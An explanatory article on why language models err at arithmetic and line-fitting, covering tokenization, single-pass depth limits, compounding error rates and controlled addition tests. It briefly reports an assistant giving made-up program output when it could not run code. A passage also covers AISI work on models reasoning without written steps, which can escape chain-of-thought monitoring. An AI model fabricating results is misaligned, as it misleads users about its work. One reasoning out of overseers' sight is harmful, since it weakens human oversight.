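# Why language models make errors when they calculate and fit data in prose

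## How a language model produces a number

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing, and the training adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program predicts well what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained further to answer requests. People also give them numerical tasks, such as adding up expenses, fitting a line to measurements or improving a machine's settings. The computer that runs the model performs billions of multiplications for every word it produces, but none of them is the multiplication the user asked for. The model produces the answer to a calculation by the same process as any other text, and the answer is sometimes wrong.

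### Tokens and single passes

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Each token comes from a fixed vocabulary and may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that appears most often in a sample of text. This works well for prose but splits numbers inconsistently. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) points out that in the tokenizer of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, a number such as 710 might have its own token while 711 had none.

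Developers have since adopted more regular schemes, which differ between models. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) lists Google's PaLM, Meta's early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen as using one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight models have a token for every number of up to three digits. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 split long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left, and that Claude Opus 4.1 appears to do the same, judging by the token counts that Anthropic's interface returns. It also reports that Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3 seem to use one token per digit.

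When a number is cut into three-digit tokens from the left, the same token can stand for different amounts. The number 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0, so the token 830 stands for 8.3 million, while in 83020 it stands for 83 thousand. *IGC* (2025), a proposal for building a calculator into Llama 3.1, notes that a digit's place value depends on the length of the whole number, which no single token contains. Written as 8,302,080, the number splits into 8, 302 and 080, with the commas as separate tokens, and in some models this alone improves accuracy. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, lists remedies that go further, including xVal, which drops digit tokens and feeds the size of a number into the model directly.

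In an ordinary language model, each token enters as an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. The embedding of 153 need not be close to that of 154, so the model can learn the sizes of numbers only from how people use them in text. Dutulescu and colleagues ask how often 153 would have to occur in the training text before a model could tell it apart from 154.

The embeddings then go through a stack of layers, each of which combines information from the tokens so far. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Each run, called a pass, produces one token. Every pass uses the same number of layers, however hard the sum is.

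A calculator, by contrast, follows an explicit procedure that ordinary software can carry out without a learned model. Dalton (2026) calls this a conventional algorithm in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. For addition, the procedure is the one children learn at school, though a calculator uses a binary version. In 4,538 + 2,462, the ones column is 8 + 2 = 10, which gives a 0 and a carry of 1. The tens column is 3 + 6 + 1 = 10 and the hundreds column is 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, so each also gives a 0 and a carry of 1. The thousands column is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so the answer is 7,000. The machine repeats the same step at every column, using only two digits and a carry.

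A language model writes from left to right, so when it adds 4,358 and 2,642 to get 7,000, it must write the 7 first. That leading digit depends on the last digits of the inputs. If the second number were 2,641, no column would carry and the answer would be 6,999. A model that answers at once must produce the leading digit before it has written anything about the columns to the right, so any computation that accounts for the three carries must happen inside its layers, in one pass.

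### Three ways to get an answer

There are three ways a model can arrive at 7,000.

A language model can answer directly, so that the number is the first thing it writes. Bie and colleagues tried to get direct answers with a prompt that gave the problem and added "Write just the answer." The model makes one pass for each token, so a direct answer can take several. With three-digit tokens, 7000 takes two passes, one for 700 and one for the final 0, and a fifty-digit sum takes seventeen.

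A model can instead write out its reasoning, also called chain of thought. To add two numbers, it writes "8 + 2 = 10, write 0, carry 1," continues through the columns from right to left, and gives the total at the end. Each step is small, and its result stays in the text, where every later pass can use it, so the model doesn't have to keep the carry inside its layers.

There is some evidence that the written steps themselves help a model calculate correctly. Dalton gave sums of two, four and six digits to three successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with and without written steps. Dalton then gave each version the steps that another version had written and asked for the total. Accuracy depended mainly on which version had written the steps, and hardly at all on which version finished the sum. Steps from the final stage helped all three versions.

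The third way is to use a tool. The model writes a line of code such as `print(4538 + 2462)`, and the software around it runs the line in a Python interpreter and returns 7000 as new text for the model to use in its reply. The interpreter adds exactly, but the model still has to call the tool, write the right program and copy the result, all one token at a time. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution added far more reliably than the other models in their test. Its remaining errors came from sums where it had not used the tool or had miscopied the tool's output.

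The user may see the same "7,000" in all three cases. Many current models generate reasoning that the user doesn't see. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide from the time of GPT-5.5, explains that reasoning tokens come before the reply and that developers can request a summary of them but cannot read them. The model can also reason between tool calls. Some models accept a setting of "none", which switches reasoning off. Anthropic says that reasoning is on by default in Claude 5 and later models, and that its text is hidden unless the developer opts in to seeing it. Developers cannot switch reasoning off on Claude Fable 5.1, and according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, the model sets the amount of reasoning. ChatGPT users can choose a level with a slider that runs from Instant to Pro. OpenAI warns that on the Plus and Pro plans, typing "think harder" does not automatically move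 a request to a higher level.

The programmer Armin Ronacher observed in August 2026 that hidden reasoning is ordinary text that the model writes before its answer and a parser then sends to a separate stream. Hidden reasoning therefore counts as written reasoning, and an instruction to write just the answer applies only to the displayed text. A model that displays only an answer may still have written out every column of the calculation first.

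It can be hard to tell whether a chatbot has a tool that can calculate, because chat windows with and without one can look much alike. ChatGPT writes and runs Python for some data-analysis tasks, and OpenAI tells users in *Data analysis with ChatGPT* to review the code and its output before relying on them. In Le Chat, the assistant of the French company Mistral, the equivalent tool is off until the user turns it on, according to Mistral's *How do I use Code Interpreter to run Python code*.

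People sometimes write as if a language model has tools that it lacks. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) screened 11,429 programming conversations from a public collection made between April 2023 and May 2024. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had no tools, but users treated it as a calculator or equation solver in 85 conversations and told it to run code in 84. Sometimes it replied with made-up program output. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that some of these users may only have been testing the assistant. Still, a report that a model got a sum wrong means little unless we know which model it was, when it was used, and whether it could write out steps or run code.

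### Fitting a rule to data

Addition has one right answer and a familiar procedure. Fitting, which is less familiar, means finding a simple rule that connects a few pairs of inputs and outputs. For example, if the inputs are 1, 2 and 3 and the outputs are 2, 3 and 7, no straight line passes through all three points, so we need a way to decide which line comes closest.

The usual measure is squared error. For each point, take the gap between the actual output and the line's output, square it, and add up the squares. Squaring stops gaps above and below the line from cancelling out, and it makes one large miss count more than several small ones with the same total. The line "double the input" gives 2, 4 and 6. It misses by 0, 1 and 1, for a squared error of 2. The line "multiply by 2.5 and subtract 1" gives 1.5, 4 and 6.5. It hits none of the points exactly, but its squared error is 0.25 + 1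 + 0.25 = 1.5, the lowest of any straight line. The two numbers that define this line, 2.5 and −1, are its parameters. Fitting a line means choosing the parameters that make the squared error as small as possible. For a straight line, standard formulas give them directly.

A language model can face this task in two forms. In the first, called in-context regression, it gets the three pairs and a new input, say 4, and must supply the output, which is 9 on the best line. The model's weights don't change, and it has only the examples in the prompt to work from. In the second, it must state the rule itself, a slope of 2.5 and an intercept of −1.

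Fitting a line and calculating with it are separate tasks, and success at one is weaker evidence of success at the other than it might seem. "Double the input and add 1" also gives 9 for an input of 4, although it fits the three points badly, with a squared error of 5. So a model that writes 9 has not shown that it found the best line, or any line. A model can also state the rule correctly and then miscalculate 2.5 × 4 − 1.

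### Method errors and execution errors

A language model can get a wrong answer through a method error or an execution error. A method error is the choice of a wrong formula, type of rule or procedure. For example, a model asked for the line with the least squared error might simply join the first and last points. Its arithmetic could be correct, but the resulting rule, "multiply by 2.5 and subtract 0.5", would not be the best line. An execution error is a mistake in carrying out the right procedure. For example, the model might choose the right formulas but calculate the average of 2, 3 and 7 as 5 instead of 4, and so get "multiply by 2.5 and subtract 0".

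A test that marks only the final answer cannot distinguish errors in setting up a calculation from errors in evaluating it. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, therefore tested the two steps separately. In one problem, a worker earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. In one version the model had to give only the expression, 12 × (50/60), and in another it was given the expression and had to work out the value, 10. Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models, answering without written steps, made fewer errors in setting up expressions than in evaluating them. When four of the models could write out steps, their average accuracy rose by 58.7 percentage points at evaluating expressions, but by only 6.7 points at setting up the same problems with letters in place of numbers. The models still made errors in setup. The largest model, with 32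 billion weights, set up 76.8% of the lettered problems correctly, and the 8-billion-weight Llama set up 45.7%.

Another approach is to give the model the method and see what still goes wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a list that paired words with whole numbers, then named one word per turn and had them keep a running total, so they had nothing to plan. Qwen3-32B, answering directly, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. The paper concludes that other researchers have mistaken failures of execution for an inability to reason. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) also supplied a plan, to LLaDA, a model that fills in a passage over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Of 169 failures on school word problems that the researchers sorted by hand,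 59.2% had a correct plan but wrong arithmetic, and 16.0% had a faulty plan. The low share of faulty plans is not very surprising, since LLaDA was given its plan.

Not everyone separates errors of calculation from errors of reasoning. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) counts basic arithmetic errors as failures of reasoning. This classification settles little by itself, because the paper's definition is broad enough to include almost any answer that departs from the facts. But the paper also cites research that traces arithmetic errors to shallow pattern-matching and rules of thumb used in place of an algorithm. If that research is right, "execution error" may be the wrong name for some of these mistakes. A child who forgets a carry knows long addition and has slipped, whereas a model that writes 6,000 for 4,538 + 2,462 may have had no procedure to follow.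 When the model writes out its steps, a reader can at least look for the line that went wrong. When it gives only the answer, the reader can't tell from a wrong digit whether the model carried out a sound procedure badly or had no procedure at all.

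## What theory predicts about long calculations

When a language model answers directly, it has to do the whole calculation in the few passes that produce the answer. Theorists have studied how much calculation those passes can do, and how much more is possible when the model writes out its steps. But even if mistakes are rare at each step, a written calculation with hundreds of steps is likely to contain one.

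### What fits in a single pass

Most language models are transformers, in which each layer updates the embeddings of all the tokens in parallel. The layers must run one after another because each uses the previous layer's output. A model with 80 layers therefore does 80 rounds of work in sequence, whether the prompt contains two numbers or two thousand.

Some long calculations need few rounds when done in parallel. One person adding a thousand numbers has to do 999 additions in a row, but a large group can finish in ten rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the resulting totals in pairs, and so on. Theorists apply a stricter standard and ask which problems parallel work can solve in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input becomes.

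They usually answer it with circuits built from AND, OR and NOT gates, plus majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. A gate may take any number of inputs. *Let Me Think!* (2025) defines the class TC⁰ as the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, while the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that TC⁰ circuits can reproduce whatever a transformer computes in one pass, assuming that the precision of the model's internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice, so making the numbers more precise wouldn't let a transformer compute anything outside TC⁰ in one pass. No transformer with a fixed number of layers can therefore solve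 a problem outside TC⁰ in one pass for inputs of every length.

Tracing connections through a network is probably such a problem. Suppose a prompt lists pairs of towns joined by a road and asks whether you can drive from one town to another. A natural parallel method first finds every town within two roads of the start, then within four, then eight. Each round doubles the distance covered, but a larger network still needs more rounds. *Let Me Think!* concludes that transformers of fixed depth cannot solve this problem directly, given standard assumptions in complexity theory.

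These limits are conditional. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* shows that transformers cannot compute every function in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, if P is larger than L, the class that needs only a very small working memory. Theorists widely believe that P is larger, but the paper assumes this without proving it. The theorem also concerns inputs that grow without end. It doesn't set a limit at any particular length, and a model with enough layers might handle every network of up to a thousand towns.

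Ordinary arithmetic is in TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can add, multiply and divide two long numbers, and total a long list. The formula for the slope of a best-fitting line uses only these operations, so it is also in TC⁰. A circuit can add two numbers at fixed depth by finding all the carries at once instead of working column by column. A column receives a carry if some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to at least 9. In 4,358 + 2,642, the ones column adds up to 10 and the tens and hundreds columns add up to 9 each, so the thousands column receives a carry. The circuit can check every column for this condition in parallel.

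So when a model starts its answer to that sum with a 6, the circuit theorems don't explain the mistake, because there are weights that would get it right. Either training didn't find them, or it found weights that work only some of the time.

### How much models can do without writing

In practice, models have failed well inside the theoretical limit. In one version of their running-total test, Sinha and colleagues gave models several words at once and asked for the sum of the matching numbers, none of which had more than two digits. When answering directly, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models of 2025, could add no more than six numbers with at least 80% accuracy. Sinha and colleagues connect this with earlier proofs that transformers need written steps for sequential tasks. But they acknowledge that the sum can in theory be computed in parallel, so those proofs can't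 explain why the models failed.

Newer models can work out much more without writing down their steps, at least in mathematics. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, tracks this ability because people monitor AI systems partly by reading their written reasoning. Its measurements appear in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (December 2026). According to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model the institute had tested earlier could only solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

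These minutes estimate how hard the problems are for people and don't count sequential steps. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes looking for an idea that a model can produce immediately from its training. The result is a large jump in ability, but it doesn't show that Astra could do 40 minutes of long multiplication without writing anything down.

Part of the improvement seems to come from better prediction of text in general. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that OpenAI's models reason better without written steps when their base models have lower perplexity, meaning that they predict text better. A base model has not yet had the further training that makes it an assistant. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of the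 same strong correlation.

Wang and colleagues also found that some changes in architecture help. One candidate is the looped transformer, which sends its embeddings through the same layers several times before it produces a token. draganover notes that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. Looping gives a pass more rounds of sequential work without adding weights. If the number of loops is fixed, the pass still has a fixed depth, so the circuit theorems still apply with a larger constant. They would not apply to a model that looped more often on longer problems.

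### What written steps add

Written reasoning lets a model do more sequential steps than its fixed number of layers allows in one pass, because each token produced from the last layer's output becomes input to the first layer. Counting each layer as one step, a model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can do up to 80,000 steps in sequence. Only the written token returns to the first layer. Later passes can also use what earlier passes computed internally, but a result from layer 50 is available only to the layers above 50.

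How much this adds depends on how many steps the model writes. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) collects the known results, and the table below states them in terms of the input length n.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| In proportion to log n | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| In proportion to n | Everything that takes linear time, and nothing that takes more than quadratic time |
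| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can |

For an input of a thousand tokens, log n is about ten, so the first row means that a handful of written steps leaves a transformer in the same class as a direct answer. In the theory, the gain comes from reasoning that grows with the problem. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits the result about P to Merrill and Sabharwal. It also describes a result by Li and colleagues that written steps let a model of fixed depth solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need layers in proportion to their length.

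These results rest on idealised models. The two middle rows assume that attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens, averages over the best matches and ignores everything else. Trained models also draw on weaker matches. More importantly, the theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training on text will find them. They also assume that every pass produces the right token, whereas a real model sometimes produces the wrong one.

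### How small errors compound

Suppose a calculation has n steps, and the model gets each one wrong with probability p, and so right with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, we can multiply the probabilities of getting each step right. The chance that all n steps are right is then (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001, the model makes an average of one error per thousand steps, so the whole calculation is right about 61% of the time at 500 steps and 37% at 1,000. Fitting a line to 100 points by the standard formulas takes 200 multiplications and nearly 400 additions. At the same error rate, the model would do all of them correctly about 55% of the time. How much an error changes the slope depends on where in the calculation it occurs.

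The formula has encouraged pessimism about language models. Sinha and colleagues say that their assumptions resemble those of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, whose 2023 slides included one titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". But they also use the formula to argue that a small gain in accuracy per step can let a model complete much longer calculations. The chance of success drops to one half after ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p) steps, or roughly 0.69/p. For p = 0.001 this is 693 steps. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.0005, its accuracy on a single step rises only from 99.9% to 99.95%, which would barely affect its score on a test of short problems. Yet the number of steps doubles to 1,386. This is why the title of their paper calls diminishing returns an "illusion".

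Both conclusions depend on the assumptions, which there is good reason to doubt. Errors may cluster in some runs, which would make the formula too pessimistic. If half of a model's runs are free of errors because the model used a tidy layout, and the other half have an error rate of 0.002, the average is still 0.001, but about 57% of the runs would complete 1,000 steps without an error, compared with 37% under independence. The formula can also be too optimistic if the error rate rises as the calculation goes on. Researchers can check independence, as they have for carry errors in long addition.

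The formula also assumes that errors are never corrected, but a model that writes out its work can check it. If checking corrected nine errors in ten, an error rate of 0.001 per step would fall to 0.0001, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps with no uncorrected errors would rise from 37% to 90%. However, the model checks its work by the same fallible process, so it can miss an error or change a correct line to a wrong one.

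### Tests that supply the plan

The running-total test helps show what happens over many steps because it tests only execution. The model only had to look up a number between −99 and 99 and add it to the total. Sinha and colleagues found that models were much more accurate at either operation alone than at both together.

In tests of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of several sizes that answered directly, the larger models went more turns before making a mistake. The best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake in most of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. For it to happen within 15, the rate must average about 4.5%, so errors must have become more frequent after the almost perfect first turn.

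Accuracy might have fallen because the conversation was getting longer, which can make models less accurate whatever it contains, or because it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these effects by rewriting the earlier turns so that either all the totals were right or a chosen share were wrong, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model made the right change to the previous total, even when that total was wrong.

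Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, although this drop had almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion weights. Errors in the history lowered accuracy further, and the more there were, the worse even the largest models did when they answered directly. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a page full of errors is another error. If so, the errors are not independent, because one mistake raises the chance of the next.

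However, when Qwen3 reasoning models used the written reasoning they had learned through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful answers, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because the training favored correct answers over likely continuations, or because the software removed the reasoning from previous turns, so each turn started fresh. Another trial gives some support to the second explanation, because removing the earlier history also helped models without this training. Simply prompting a model to check its answers or write out its steps did not fix the problem.

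Written reasoning also let models add far more numbers in a single turn. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning counterpart of DeepSeek-V3, managed more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176, all with at least 80% accuracy. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one uncorrected error per 10,000 numbers, and Gemini's about one per 540. These were the leading models of 2025, so the figures show how much written steps helped, and how widely models differed, at that time.

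Sinha and colleagues used a simple task, and they describe their results as observations about current models, which further training might change, not as inherent properties of transformers. Their measure of a whole run does not count later corrections in a model's favor. Even so, the test shows that a single error rate from short problems is a poor guide to long ones.

### Written reasoning as gradient descent

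Calculations that improve an answer over repeated rounds can go wrong even without a slip, because a round may not bring the answer closer to the correct one. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, analyzed this problem mathematically for fitting a linear rule to examples in a prompt.

They start with gradient descent, a standard way to fit parameters without solving for them directly. It begins with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. Suppose the true rule is "double the input" and the first guess for the multiplier is 0. If each step removes half of the remaining gap, the next guesses are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2. If each step instead overshoots, so that the gap changes sign and grows by a fifth, the next guesses are 4.4 and −0.88, and later ones move further and further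 from 2.

Takanami and Pehlevan studied a very small transformer with one layer and a simplified form of attention. In training, it saw many regression problems and learned to estimate the parameters of each in one step. At test time it wrote down its estimate, read it back along with the examples, and produced a better one. They show that each such step is a gradient step, reshaped by a matrix **A** that the model learned in training. After t steps, the remaining error is

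**w** − **ŵ**ₜ = (**I** − **AS**/α)ᵗ **w**

where **w** holds the true parameters, **ŵ**ₜ is the estimate, **I** is the identity matrix, **S** summarises the inputs in the prompt, and α is the number of examples per parameter. The same matrix multiplies the error at every step. What happens in the long run depends on whether that matrix shrinks the error in every direction.

If the model has trained on enough different problems and the prompt has more examples than parameters, the error shrinks exponentially towards zero as the chain gets longer. More examples make each step more effective. With unlimited training problems and no noise in the data, the paper's formula implies that each step of a long chain removes about 11% of the squared error when there are two examples per parameter, and about 78% when there are sixteen.

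With fewer examples than parameters, further steps stop helping because the prompt doesn't contain enough information. The process is stable, but its error settles above zero. For example, one point isn't enough to find both the slope and the intercept of a line, however long the reasoning. Even with unlimited training problems, a prompt with half as many examples as parameters leaves half of the initial squared error.

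When there are too few training problems, extra steps eventually make the answer worse. The learned update is slightly wrong in some directions, and repeating it magnifies the error. Suppose one part of the error starts at 1 and halves at each step, while another starts at 0.01 and grows by a fifth. After five steps both parts are about 0.03 or less, and the estimate is very good. After 30 steps the first is almost zero, but the second has grown to 2.4, and the answer is worse than the initial guess. Takanami and Pehlevan call this overthinking. They calculate that the best number of steps increases as training improves, in inverse proportion to the gap between the variety of training problems and a critical value. At that value, with enough examples in the prompt, the error still falls to zero, but much more slowly than exponentially.

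One step in their derivation still lacks a rigorous proof, though the formula agrees closely with their simulations. They also trained less restricted models on problems with 50 parameters, including one model with the softmax attention that ordinary transformers use. The same broad patterns appeared, but the error fell more gradually.

This is still very different from a chatbot fitting a line in prose. Each "written step" in the theory is a complete list of parameters, which the model produces by matrix multiplication without having to write out digits. The model therefore does not make the slips that the compounding formula describes. It repeatedly applies a flawed update correctly, which is closer to a method error than an execution error, so even careful checking of the arithmetic would find no mistake.

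In a second paper, *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026), Takanami and Pehlevan gave the model worked examples, each showing several steps of gradient descent. With enough examples, the model learned the exact procedure and could continue for more steps than the examples showed. Longer examples reduced the number of problems it needed. For a rule with 100 parameters and at least 100 data points per problem, three-step examples would have to cover more than 50 problems.

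With too few demonstrations, long reasoning could fail in two ways. In some conditions, each step added a new error that later steps did not correct, so the total error grew in proportion to the number of steps and the squared error grew with the square of that number. In others, each step multiplied the errors already present, and the squared error grew exponentially. When the training problems had few data points, adding demonstrations at first made long reasoning worse, so a model that had partly learned a procedure could make larger errors by repeating it than one that had learned less. Long reasoning became stable only with a larger number of demonstrations.

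## Controlled tests of addition and multiplication

In theory, a transformer can add two long numbers correctly in a single pass. Researchers test how often trained models do so by giving them random addition problems and comparing each digit of their answers with the correct total. The wrong digits often follow a pattern, which gives some evidence of what went wrong.

### Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

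Bie and colleagues at Google published a test of this kind in February 2026. They generated 100 pairs of random numbers of each length from 1 to 100 digits, for a total of 10,000 sums. They gave every sum to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the ability to run code. They also tried wordings other than "Write just the answer", but none made the models significantly more accurate.

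The marking was lenient because a program removed the commas from each reply and took the string of digits closest to the correct sum. A reply that gave the right sum and then rejected it for a wrong one still counted as correct. Even so, every model without code became much less accurate as the numbers grew longer, and most were already making mistakes at 20 digits. Models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones, though.

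The researchers looked for two error patterns, and nearly 18,000 wrong answers matched at least one of them. They tested seven set-ups on 10,000 sums each, so at least a quarter of all the answers must have been wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code, because it usually calculated the sum with a short Python script.

### Misaligned numbers and close carries

Someone adding on paper first lines the numbers up, with ones under ones and tens under tens. A misalignment error is an answer that would be right if one of the numbers were shifted sideways. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011. Shifting the first number one place to the left changes the sum to 5,555,550 + 123,456, which is 5,679,006, so an answer starting with 567900 would count as misaligned.

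Bie and colleagues checked for slips of up to ten places in either direction and required the first six digits to match. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time. They didn't require a longer match because a model that has made one error tends to make more.

The other pattern involves carrying errors at columns that add up to exactly 9 or 10, including any carry from the right. Bie and colleagues call these columns close carries. In 11 + 19 = 30, the ones column adds up to 10, and a model that misses the carry starts its answer with a 2. In 10 + 19 = 29, the ones column adds up to 9, and a model that carries anyway starts with a 3. The researchers counted a close carry error only when the leftmost wrong digit was off by one in the direction the mistaken carry would produce. About one column in five is a close carry, so a 100-digit sum contains about 20 chances to make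 this error.

The two patterns together cover most of every model's mistakes:

| Model | Mistakes that fit either pattern |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (no code) | 92.4% |

Most of Claude's mistakes were close carry errors, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's came from misaligning the numbers. More than a third of GPT-5's mistakes fit neither pattern. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct sum and sometimes thousands of digits long.

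A carry error often leaves most of the answer's digits correct, while a misalignment can make nearly all of them wrong. However, a missing carry doesn't prove that the model was adding column by column.

### How number splitting affects errors

Misalignment seems to depend partly on how the tokenizer splits a number. With GPT-5's three-digit tokens, a 30-digit number fills ten tokens exactly, while a 31-digit number leaves one digit alone in a token. GPT-5 added more accurately when the number of digits was a multiple of three. The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which appear to split numbers the same way, also rose and fell in a three-digit cycle. Models with one token per digit showed no such cycle.

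The size of the shift also suggests that tokens play a role. GPT-4o and Claude most often shifted a number by three places, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one. In every model except GPT-5, the second number nearly always shifted to the right. Bie and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the habit of writing the longer number first.

One-digit tokens aren't necessarily better. The models that use them tended to make more misalignment errors overall, and the researchers suggest that longer tokens may help keep numbers aligned as long as every token is full. But the models compared differ in many ways besides their tokenizers, so these results don't show which token length is better. Adding commas makes some models more accurate, which is better evidence about the effect of tokenization because the model stays the same and only the splitting changes.

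### Are carry errors independent?

Bie and colleagues also used the close carries to test the compounding formula's assumption that errors are independent. They took sums, typically about 75 digits long, that had exactly 15 close carries, and counted how many of these carries each model got right before its first failure. If each close carry independently has the same chance *p* of going wrong, the probability that a model gets exactly *i* right before its first failure is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ.

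The counts were often close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. The main exception was that several models were less likely to fail at the last close carry. This may be because the last digits have few columns to their right, so the models have less to take into account.

This contrasts with the running-total test, in which earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. One difference is that each running total builds on the previous one, while the correct digits of a sum depend only on the two numbers in the prompt. But the addition test follows each answer only as far as its first close carry error, so it shows that the risk stays roughly constant up to that point, but not how the model behaves afterwards.

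### Why carries are hard from left to right

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) offers an explanation for the borderline columns. It proposes that when models answer directly, they use a shortcut and work out each digit from only its own column and the column immediately to its right.

In 147 + 293, the hundreds digits add up to 3, plus any carry from the tens. The tens digits add up to 13, or 14 with a carry from the ones, so the carry into the hundreds is 1 either way. The shortcut therefore gets the first digit, 4, without using the ones column.

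In 147 + 255, the tens column adds up to 9. The first digit of the answer is 3 unless the ones column carries a 1, which raises the tens total to 10 and makes the first digit 4. A model that ignores the ones column can only guess the first digit. Here 7 + 5 is 12, so there is a carry and the answer is 402.

When adding two numbers, the shortcut is uncertain only if the next column adds up to 9. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the shortcut should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, but they treat all 19 possible totals, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. Ten of the hundred possible pairs of digits add up to 9, more than for any other total, so the figure for random numbers should be about 95%.

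When asked to add two three-digit numbers without a worked example, Gemma-2-2B got the first digit of the answer right 92.2% of the time, Mistral-7B 94.0% and Gemma-2-9B 98.8%. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy was higher than the shortcut's under either calculation, so it was probably using some information from the ones column.

The researchers also sorted sums by which column determined whether to carry into the hundreds. When it was the tens column, Mistral-7B got 99% or 100% of the answers completely right. When it was the ones column, accuracy fell to 77% for sums with a carry, such as 246 + 155 = 401, and to 71% for sums without one, such as 256 + 142 = 398. The shortcut correctly predicts which sums are hard, but pure guessing would get only half of the first digits right, and the models Baeumel and colleagues tested usually did better.

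Their examples also show that a wrong first digit can lead a model to change the later digits to suit it. After starting the answer to 246 + 155 with a 3 instead of a 4, a model tended to write 391, which is closer to the correct 401 than 301 would be. Similarly, a model that started the answer to 256 + 142 with a 4 went on to write 400, where the correct answer is 398.

Adding more numbers makes the shortcut less reliable because larger carries become possible. With four numbers, the ones column can carry up to 3, so a tens column that sums to 28 before the carry can pass on either 2 or 3. The researchers calculate that the shortcut gets the first digit right 87.8% of the time, or about 85% for random digits. As they increased the count from two numbers to eleven, the models' accuracy fell roughly as predicted, though it was lower than predicted when there were many numbers.

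Longer tokens change where the difficulty occurs but do not remove it. Llama 3 writes three digits at a time, so it can produce a three-digit answer in one pass. But for 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, it must write 223 before 016. The carry that turns 222 into 223 starts in the tens column and passes through the hundreds. Llama 3 handled carries that began in the hundreds column, next to the token boundary, but was much less accurate when they began one column further away, in the tens. The 70-billion-weight version showed the same weakness.

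### Carrying as a noisy estimate

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the same near misses to what they call noisy quantisation. In their account, a model makes a continuous estimate of the value coming from the columns to the right, then quantises it by rounding down to a whole number, which is the carry.

They call the exact value the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

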